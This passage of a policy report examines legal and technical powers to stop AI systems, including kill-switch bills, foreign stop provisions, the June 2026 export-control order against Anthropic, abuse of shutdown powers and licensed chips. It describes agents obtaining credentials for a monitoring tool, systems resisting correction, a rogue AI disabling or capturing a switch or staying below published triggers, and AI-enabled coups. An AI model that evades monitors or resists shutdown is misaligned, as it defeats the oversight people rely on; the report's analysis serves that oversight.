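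Lieu's bill has attracted more support. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, joined Lieu on 8 October in calling for a required kill switch. On 9 November Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass his bill before the end of its term. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

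Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu, who will then chair the House Democrats, could reintroduce his. His party won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that it had not settled how to handle AI. Its leader in the House had not ruled out a special panel, while some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

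### Powers in other countries

The table compares the two American bills with the main stop provisions in the European Union and Asia.

| Law or bill | Who decides | What must happen first | How fast | What stops | Review or other limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | No deadline in hours | A large company's AI system, or some of its users' access | Reconsideration by the Secretary; appeals court |
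| AI Emergency Button Act (US bill) | The company | Whatever the company considers an emergency | The company chooses | The company's own model | No government order to review |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission judges it necessary | No fixed deadline | The supply of a general-purpose model | EU courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organization using a high-risk system | Reason to think its use may be a risk | "Without undue delay" | That organization's own use | It must inform the provider and the authorities |
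| South Korea, informatization act, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No fixed deadline | A running system or service | The recipient may refuse for good cause |
| Vietnam, AI law, Article 12 | Developers and providers, or a government agency | A serious incident | The agency need not wait for the company to act | The system | The agency may act only when necessary |
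| China, generative AI measures, Article 21 | Regulators | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Usually after warnings and a deadline | The service | The company can usually correct the violation first |

Article 93 describes the Commission's power as a "request", but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest penalty under the American bill. The power covers the supply of a model, so it may not apply to one still in internal testing. The EU act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar control, but according to Perez no public authority may press it. Companies must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type.

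South Korea's power comes closest to an emergency stop. An agency can request a stop before harm occurs, from a developer, a provider or a user. But the request would fail if the recipient had no means of shutting the system down, and the government can only recommend that companies build one. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a clause on funding research into how to do it. Because the threshold for a request is harm to life or body, the power would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face unless officials thought that the stolen access endangered someone.

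In Vietnam, the agency can require a suspension or recall even if the company is already dealing with the incident. Systems that were running before the law took effect in March 2026 have 12 or 18 months to comply. During that time, officials can ask for a system to be suspended if they find a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

China's rules mainly concern the content AI services generate for the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it. Rules for human-like chat services, in force since July 2026, also require a provider that finds a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep records. A provider that refuses to correct a violation faces an order to stop. Where no other law sets a penalty, it also faces a fine of at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or twice that if someone's life or health is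 harmed.

The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez's survey. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, lets anyone halt a running system. Both require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither specifies what the official who receives the report should do. According to MeriTalk, Oregon's governor has ordered the state to draft safeguards for the AI it buys and to consider requiring a kill switch in some systems, but purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the state.

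### What forty instruments cover

Perez looked for stop provisions in 40 instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found binding ones in seven. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, are aimed at an AI system in operation. The other four stop a service or a particular use. One of these, California's AI Transparency Act, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of finding that the customer has disabled the labeling of AI-generated content.

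None of the instruments in force covers the servers, processors or power supply, which matter most when a rogue AI is running on machines its developer doesn't control. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability in some circumstances. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every derivative under their control, but the governor vetoed it.

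Perez finds that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying a model's development or release but not for halting a model that is already running. OpenAI still built its Control Room, which suggests that a company's policy can be a poor guide to what it is able to do.

The survey also understates what governments can do, because it leaves out laws not written for AI. In June, for example, the government used export controls. In 2010 and 2011, emergency court proceedings in the United States targeted the unidentified operators of Waledac and Coreflood, two networks of hijacked computers. Court orders of this kind can reach machines that no AI law mentions, but Perez notes that investigators must first find the infrastructure, and the harm may continue while they look.

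He proposes filling the gap with a new emergency power. An agency could order compute providers, companies that host models, and gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. This power would cover cloud firms, which the AI Kill Switch Act mostly doesn't. The agency would still have to issue an order for each case. To stop a worm as fast as Slammer, it would have to approve a rule in advance and let software apply it.

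### Whether authority is what is missing

Giving officials more power helps only if a lack of power prevents stops. Perez tested this on the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms from AI. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified 1,400 incidents under fixed instructions. Perez had set out beforehand how disagreements would be resolved, and he decided some of the hard cases himself. After he removed incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

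Nothing stopped the AI system in 972 of them, or 80 percent. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- a private organization's decision, such as withdrawing a product (76)
- a government agency (58)
- a court (41)
- a platform or cloud provider (34)
- a technical cutoff built into the system (32)

Perez then asked what had been missing in the 972 incidents. In 340 of them, a stop was available and nobody used it. In 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or compel its use, and in 126, the technology had not been built. On these totals, lack of legal authority looks like the main problem.

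The results differ by type of system. Perez counted a system as agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps and acted on the world with little supervision. The first two rows below are calculated from his percentages and totals.

| | Non-agentic systems | Systems assisting a human decision | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| Stop available but not used | 190 | 103 | 47 |
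| Legal authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Missing authority explains 64 percent of the failures to stop non-agentic systems but only 6 percent of the failures to stop agentic ones. In another 37 percent of the agentic failures, the technology to stop the system was missing. In the remaining 57 percent, somebody could have stopped the system but did not, much like OpenAI's on-call team in June.

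If rogue AI follows the same pattern, a duty to build and test a switch would help more than a new power to order its use. The AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Emergency Button Act both include the duty to build one. An outside order could still help if a company had a switch and would not use it, but only if the official knew more than the company or judged the evidence better. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has argued that a kill switch is "not enough" and that companies should focus on continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle. Monitoring would help in cases where people left a switch unused because they had not noticed the danger.

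But the agentic figures are a weak basis for predicting rogue AI. Of the 30 incidents that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Perez does not break down the five that lacked authority, so software agents account for at most 11 of the 35. A car that cannot detect a white trailer against a bright sky has a very different problem from an agent that has stolen a password. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok, which kept raising a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

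The total of 506 also depends on a classification rule. Perez instructed the AI systems to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, and both systems cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Someone who thought those harms persisted because platforms lack reliable technology to screen them out could move all 249 to the other category, which would lower the legal share from 80 percent to 41 percent. The rule has little effect on the agentic figures, which include only five legal gaps.

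The classifications are also uncertain. Claude and Codex agreed on whether and how a system was stopped in about 80 percent of incidents, but on whether a stop had been possible in only about 60 percent. They agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the classifications in five.

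The database records incidents that went wrong and became public, so it probably misses many successful stops. Perez used a copy from May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack would probably have counted as stopped, because Hugging Face cut it off while it was under way, 58 hours after the breach. The categories record whether a stop happened but not how long it took, so they cannot show how often a faster order would have prevented harm.

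## How a standing power to shut down can be abused

Perez's survey counts AI systems that kept doing harm because nobody stopped them. A power to stop AI systems can also do harm, because its holder may use it for purposes that have little to do with rogue AI. This can happen in three ways:

- Pretext: the holder claims to act against a danger but has another reason, such as silencing a critic.
- Scope creep: the holder applies the power to more and more cases that its authors never had in mind, perhaps in good faith.
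- Threat: the holder gets a company to do something else by warning that it will otherwise use the power.

A pretext is hard to prove because it depends on the holder's real motive. Scope creep is easier to see if there is a record of when and against whom the holder used the power. A successful threat may leave no trace, because the holder never has to carry it out.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

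On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Whether this was an abuse is disputed. Both share the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, to a smaller group of users. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), officials acted after Amazon's chief executive told them that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

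The government was worried about people misusing the models, not about a rogue AI, but the case is still a good test of how a government behaves when it can take a model away from its users at short notice. Times in the table are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials reportedly give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
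| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, late | Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access begins to return |

*Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) takes the 90-minute deadline from one unnamed source quoted by Axios. If the source is right, the deadline passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. The binding order came a little over four hours after the first call, and undoing it took 18 days, about 100 times as long.

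Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

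The stated reason was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter did not explain why this risk had suddenly become urgent.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives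 and experts signed a letter supporting the company, iTnews reports.

The order can reasonably be defended as a precaution. Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos' hacking abilities, and a major technology company had reported to officials that the safeguards had a flaw. Officials could reverse a mistaken order but not a successful attack. A source quoted in The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* says Anthropic added a safeguard against such techniques before the controls ended, which suggests the flaw was real.

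The order was also arguably overbroad and lacked an independent check. The government had already tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Demir's source. If other models could do the same things, withdrawing this one prevented little harm. On paper, the order also let an American criminal keep using the models while barring Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have helped repair the safeguards. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce then reviewed its own concerns before lifting its own order.

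The government may also have had a motive to retaliate. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. But Commerce restored the models within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute on record, to limit a new release. So the evidence that the order was too broad is much stronger than the evidence that it was a pretext for retaliation. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic or unnamed sources, and neither side has described the technical changes that ended the dispute, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

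The order looks like scope creep. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

### What a threat is worth

The June order also gave the government leverage over models that did not yet exist. According to The AZB, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on security for future releases and to report malicious activity in return for having the controls lifted, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them. These conditions all concern security, but a demand that Anthropic accept the military uses it had refused, for example, would have been a clear abuse.

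Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, but said this should not become the long-term default. OpenAI may have agreed with the government about the risk, but it had also just seen what could happen to a company that released a model the government did not like.

Limiting how long a stop can last weakens the threat of a stop as well as the stop itself. Suppose a stop would cost a company $50 million a day and last 18 days, for a total of $900 million. If the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance of the stop happening, its expected loss is $90 million, and it saves money by giving in to any demand that costs less. If a court could end a baseless stop after three days, the expected loss would fall to $15 million.

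### Internet shutdowns

Governments have much more experience shutting down the internet than shutting down AI. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. They wrote for Access Now, a group that campaigns against all internet shutdowns. The count includes orders to network operators, blocks on individual platforms, and attacks on telecommunications equipment.

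| Occasion | Shutdowns in 2025 | Reason given, if any | Apparent reason, according to Access Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | Security, in some cases | To hide atrocities and isolate civilians |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | National security or public safety | To suppress dissent |
| Elections | 12 | Precaution, in some cases | To hide irregularities and silence opponents |
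| School exams | 11 | To prevent cheating | The same |

Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns. The table leaves out other occasions, such as religious holidays.

The protest shutdowns are the best evidence of pretext. Authorities acknowledged only a third of them. When they gave a reason, it was national security or public safety, though most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. After a deadly crackdown on protesters in Togo, the authorities slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months.

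Some of the security reasons governments give may still be genuine. Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) includes Russian disruptions over "alleged drone threats" in its discussion of pretexts, but Russia is at war and drones do attack its cities.

Exam shutdowns show that a shutdown power can spread to new uses without any hidden motive. Iraq cut the internet nationwide 36 times between May and September 2025 to stop students cheating, and another 16 times in its Kurdistan region. Syria continued the practice after the fall of the Assad regime, which had started it. Students also cheat with AI, so a government that can shut down AI services might do so during exams.

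The count omits emergencies in which governments could have shut down the internet but chose not to, and most countries had no shutdowns in 2025. It therefore cannot show how likely any one government is to abuse a new power. But a power over cloud accounts and data centers would be at least as tempting to abuse as one over the internet, because news sites and messaging services run on the same machines as AI.

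### The prosecutor's email account

A private company can also cut someone off, either for its own reasons or because a government forces it to. On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to him. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) quoted court staff as saying that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address, forcing him to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

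Microsoft disputes this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while disconnecting the account. In The New York Times, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policy. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologized to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence on the matter, and it maintains that the court itself made the decisions about user access.

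These statements are largely compatible, because Smith was talking about services to the court as a whole and the staff were talking about one prosecutor's email account. They disagree about who decided to disconnect him. Whoever it was, the prosecutor, who was working in the Netherlands, lost his account after an American president issued an order that no Dutch or international body had approved.

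This was closer to a threat than a pretext, since Trump stated his purpose openly and an American company that ignores sanctions can face penalties. Because three American companies dominate the cloud market, the US government could put similar pressure on customers almost anywhere. If foreign customers respond to such abuse as Khan did, by moving to providers at home, those three companies' coverage will shrink and the power will be less useful against a real rogue AI.

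### Switching off a rival's AI

The greatest danger would come from a holder who wanted to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, do this in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to try. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could take over much of their work if it outperformed the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattacks.

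Davidson and colleagues identify three main risks. AI systems that replace human staff might be loyal only to an institution's leader, or they might have secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. A few people might also have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

A power to switch off other people's AI could give its holder exclusive access to advanced AI. Suppose three developers have equally capable systems. Someone who controls one developer and can stop the other two has the only advanced AI in operation. A court might restore the others within days, but a coup could be over by then. If the army or the police relied on the other two systems to detect attacks, they would lose that protection during the coup.

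The same power could help prevent a coup if someone else held it. For example, a court that could stop an army of AI systems loyal only to the president would have some of the influence that soldiers have now because they can refuse orders.

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced systems with several stakeholders and having governments buy critical AI from several independent providers. But having several providers gives little protection if one person can shut them all down. A government would need to check who can shut down each provider as well as who owns it.

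This argument depends on AI that can do most of what a coup's human supporters do, and nobody has yet carried out a coup this way. A more ordinary conflict of interest already exists, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google host other developers' AI and also develop their own. In June, the report against Anthropic's model came from Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's compute. The report may have been fair, but if Amazon had been able to act on it alone, it would have been judging a competitor.

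### Emergency powers that run out

Four remedies could limit these abuses without delaying the first stop: an expiry date, prompt review by a court, published triggers and compensation.

The most detailed plan for making emergency powers expire is in Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which is about terrorism. Ackerman wanted governments to be able to act at once after an attack but to find it harder and harder to keep those powers.

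| Period | What keeps the powers in force |
|---|---|
| First week, or up to two if the legislature is not in session | The executive's decision |
| Next two to three months | A majority vote |
| Next two months | A 60 percent vote |
| Next two months | A 70 percent vote |
| After that | An 80 percent vote every two months |

Under Ackerman's proposal, just over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency after six or seven months. Opposition parties would also get most of the seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. For AI, such a committee could require officials to record every request they make to a company, including telephone calls, which would help expose threats that never lead to an order.

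None of this slows the first stop, because the executive acts before anyone votes. But a week is a long time to keep a data center closed by mistake. An automatic stop could instead expire after an hour unless a person confirmed it, and that person's decision could expire after a day unless someone outside the organization agreed. Ackerman's votes would then apply only to stops that lasted more than a week. If his one-week limit had applied to the June order and Congress had not voted to extend the order, it would have ended on 19 June, 11 days earlier than it did.

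Expiry is dangerous if the stopped system really is a rogue AI. Ackerman expects the need for emergency powers to fade with time, but a rogue AI that restarts after seven months may be as dangerous as before. One answer is to let the emergency power expire only for systems stopped on suspicion. Once investigators have shown that a copy is rogue, ordinary law could keep it switched off, much as police can keep a weapon they have seized.

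A holder could also avoid the votes by making many short stops. Iraq's exam shutdowns, for example, would each have been too short to require one. Ackerman's plan partly addresses this by starting the majority needed for a new emergency at the level the last one reached and lowering it only gradually. But this doesn't affect stops that end before a first vote. A law could close that gap by adding up all the stops under the same power and requiring a vote once they totaled a week in any year.

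### Courts, published triggers and compensation

A court can review a stop while it stays in force, so review doesn't have to slow the response either. A hearing within three days of the June order could have made Commerce put its evidence in writing. Customers should also be able to request a hearing, which the AI Kill Switch Act would allow only the company to do.

Review has to be quick to prevent the next abuse. In Kenya, civil society groups have challenged four internet shutdowns before the High Court, but in 2025 the authorities blocked the messaging app Telegram during school exams for the third year in a row. Courts also need an order to examine, and governments did not admit to most of the protest shutdowns. A law could make any use of a shutdown power invalid unless the holder recorded it and gave a reason within, say, an hour.

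Published triggers make a pretext easier to spot, because outsiders can compare the holder's reason with the rule. They add no delay during an incident. But a rogue AI could read the rule and stay just below the threshold. A holder could publish what kind of evidence justifies a stop and how far the stop may extend, while showing the exact detection settings only to an independent auditor.

Having to pay compensation makes a holder take the cost of a false stop seriously. In the earlier example, shutting down a data center was worth the risk of a $10 million mistake only if the alarm was more than 17 percent likely to be true. A holder who pays nothing for false stops has no financial reason to hold off when the alarm is less likely than that to be true.

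Compensation can also make a holder too cautious. Suppose a cloud company has to pay the full $10 million for a false stop but would bear only $5 million of the $50 million loss from waiting when the alarm is true, because the rest falls on other people. It would save money by waiting until the probability that the alarm was true exceeded 10/(10 + 5), or 67 percent. A public fund would avoid this by paying the customers, though the company would then have less reason to avoid false stops. Neither arrangement would deter a government that wanted to silence its critics and was willing to pay the compensation.

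### Governments that improvise

People who accept that the power can be abused may still favor a narrow law, because governments without one improvise with powers designed for other purposes. The June order is the best evidence for this. Reddie calls export controls a blunt tool. They regulate what crosses a border, but the most advanced American models stay on servers in the United States and people abroad use them over the internet, so it is unclear what counts as an export.

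A law written for the purpose could have let officials suspend only Fable 5's cybersecurity functions, or only the accounts using the jailbreak, for a few days if they had written evidence. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process" that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Ackerman similarly argues that politicians will sacrifice rights after an attack whether or not the law provides for it, so it is better to set limits in advance.

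This argument is persuasive only if the new law replaces the old powers. Otherwise, an official who finds its requirements inconvenient can send another export-control letter. The law would have to bar officials from using export controls or sanctions to get around its limits, and courts would have to enforce the ban.

The argument also fails if the law makes shutdowns much easier. In June, the government needed Anthropic's staff to disable the models, and the company had an afternoon to ask what the danger was. If officials could operate something like OpenAI's Control Room themselves, they could cut off a model in 35 seconds, whether they were stopping a rogue AI or abusing their power.

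Legal rules have not made shutdowns rare in India. The country has rules specifically for suspending telecommunications, and the law requires the authorities to publish their orders. Yet Rosson and Anthonio counted 65 shutdowns there in 2025, more than in any other country except Myanmar. India might have had even more without the rules, and shutdowns are easier to count when the orders are published.

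To test whether a law on AI stops limits them, one would count all stops, including those under other powers, before and after it took effect. The United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model only once by June 2026. If a new law led to several stops a year without a similar rise in dangerous incidents, it would be enabling more stops than it prevented.

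## One switch as a single point of failure

The power to stop AI can cause great damage, or fail when needed, even if its holder never abuses it. Suppose one office operates a switch that reaches most of the world's AI chips. An attacker could take over the switch and use it. The switch could be broken when the office needs it. It could also work as designed and shut down a hospital's software along with the rogue AI. Such a switch would be a single point of failure, a part whose failure disables everything that relies on it.

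Guarding against one of these failures can make another more likely. For example, a spare copy of the office's password protects against losing the original but gives a thief another copy to steal.

### Ordinary faults and deliberate attacks

Ordinary faults occur independently of emergencies, so a switch that is out of service for nine hours a year, or 0.1 percent of the time, would be broken in about one emergency in a thousand. But a rogue AI that expects someone to try to stop it has a reason to disable the switch first. If it has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, the switch is about 200 times as likely to fail when needed as it would be from ordinary faults alone. The 20 percent is an invented figure, and the real one can't be estimated from maintenance records.

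An ordinary fault is very unlikely to turn a switch against its owner in a way that helps an attacker. A rogue AI that controlled the switch could stop the systems searching for it and leave its own copies running. A central switch is useful because it covers many machines, but the more it covers, the more an attacker gains by capturing it. Many copies of an AI could look for a weakness in the switch at the same time.

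There is some evidence that the systems around a switch are vulnerable. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has patched. But there is little evidence yet of AI systems attacking a switch. The two systems in Perez's survey that resisted being stopped did not attack the means of stopping them.

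### Chips that need a license

A control built into AI chips would have the widest reach of any switch, because it would work wherever the chip was. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes an operating license for the AI chips in data centers. A security module on each chip would check for an up-to-date license from the manufacturer or a regulator and block the chip if it found none. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out.

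Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how such a license could work:

1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the authorizer, the body that grants licenses.
3. The authorizer signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, which is the license.
4. The security block checks the signature against a matching public key in its circuits and adds to the chip's usage allowance.
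5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing a job that the chip cannot work without.

Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old license. The authorizer can turn off a chip by not renewing its license, so it never has to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

In this design, the faster the authorizer can stop a rogue AI, the shorter the outage that legitimate users can survive. Suppose chips renew their licenses continually and each license lasts a day. A chip then keeps working for a day after its last renewal, whether the authorizer's service has failed or the authorizer has refused to renew because the chip is running a rogue copy. In that day, rogue copies that double every six hours can multiply 16-fold. A one-hour license would limit the growth to 12 percent,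 but any outage longer than an hour would stop every chip that needed a license.

Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to leave time to restore contact by satellite or even by carrying storage devices to the site. Expiry within days is soon enough to disable smuggled chips. But if a rogue AI's copies double every six hours, a three-day license allows 12 doublings, or about 4,000 times as many copies. If they double every ten days, it allows only 23 percent more.

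Long licenses would not help a data center after a power cut. In Petrie's design, the allowance starts at zero whenever a chip is switched on, so every chip would need a new license before it could do anything. If the power cut had also disrupted communications, the data center might be unable to work even after its electricity returned.

A license also covers a chip regardless of what the chip is running, so a rogue copy on a rented server would be using a chip with a valid license. To stop the copy, the authorizer would have to identify the chip and cut off everything else running on it too. Petrie suggests that later designs could license only approved models or tasks.

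### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, rejected built-in controls in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) dates the post to early August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but its argument still deserves an answer.

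Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch in a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers so that one weakness cannot shut down a whole system. A hardwired switch creates such a weakness and puts it beyond the user's control. The post compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It lists machines that contain Nvidia's processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

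The objection is strongest against a switch that accepts an "off" command, because anyone who stole the command could stop every chip. Licenses reduce this risk. A thief with the authorizer's key could issue unlimited licenses and keep forbidden chips running, but could not stop other chips, because the real authorizer would keep renewing their licenses. To stop legitimate chips, an attacker would have to block renewals or exploit a flaw in the security blocks.

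An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another target for theft. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to approve the use of a key.

Nvidia's point about permanence is harder to answer. Petrie's design wires the public key into the chip so that nobody can alter it, but this also prevents anyone from replacing it if the matching private key is stolen, unless the designers have wired in a spare. CNAS's design has a similar problem with software. Its module could block a chip from running until the owner installed the latest firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. This would close security holes quickly, but a faulty mandatory update could disable every chip that installed it.

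Other parts of the post are less convincing. It compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 and that let officials read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. But an operating license does not need secret access to anyone's data, and CNAS explicitly rejects hidden back doors. CNAS would also apply licenses mainly to data-center chips, so most CT scanners would not be affected.

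The best argument for licenses is that they could stop chips nobody else can reach, such as smuggled chips in a hidden data center. CNAS adds that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the necessary features. iPhones use theirs to block unauthorized software, and some companies sell hardware that needs a license to run. Governments could also require the module now and begin using it only if the danger grew, but attackers could study it even while it was unused.

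### How close such chips are

Ordinary security modules are not designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists tamper protection as an open problem.

Petrie proposes putting thousands of security blocks on each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. The paper analyzes possible attacks but does not report tests on a real chip. Petrie also notes that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace existing hardware. Until then, a rogue AI could run on older chips that need no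 license.

Congress has not gone as far as CNAS. Its main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The bill would require a way to check whether exported chips had been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that location signals are only one of several options, which also include periodic inspections. The bill would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

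The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, lawmakers were still trying to get it into the final text. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, close to what CNAS proposed.

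Nvidia has moved toward tracking its chips, but not toward remote off-switches. On 30 November it said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying where chips are. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the tool is software on customers' servers, not a remote off-switch in the chip.

### Two outages

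An accident in 2024 gives an idea of what a central failure could do. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that organizations use to detect intruders. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Customers could delay new versions of the software, but this kind of update bypassed their settings.

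CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received it but did not restart the others, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours of work. Six days later, CrowdStrike said more than 97 percent of the affected systems were running again.

The second accident happened in Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region on 20 October 2025. Two copies of an automated program that managed internet addresses interfered with each other and erased the address of an important database service. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but other services had failed in the meantime, and full recovery took about 14 and a half hours. Users around the world sent more than 17 million problem reports to the website Downdetector. The outage disrupted Lloyds Bank and Signal,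 an encrypted messaging service of the kind that emergency responders might use.

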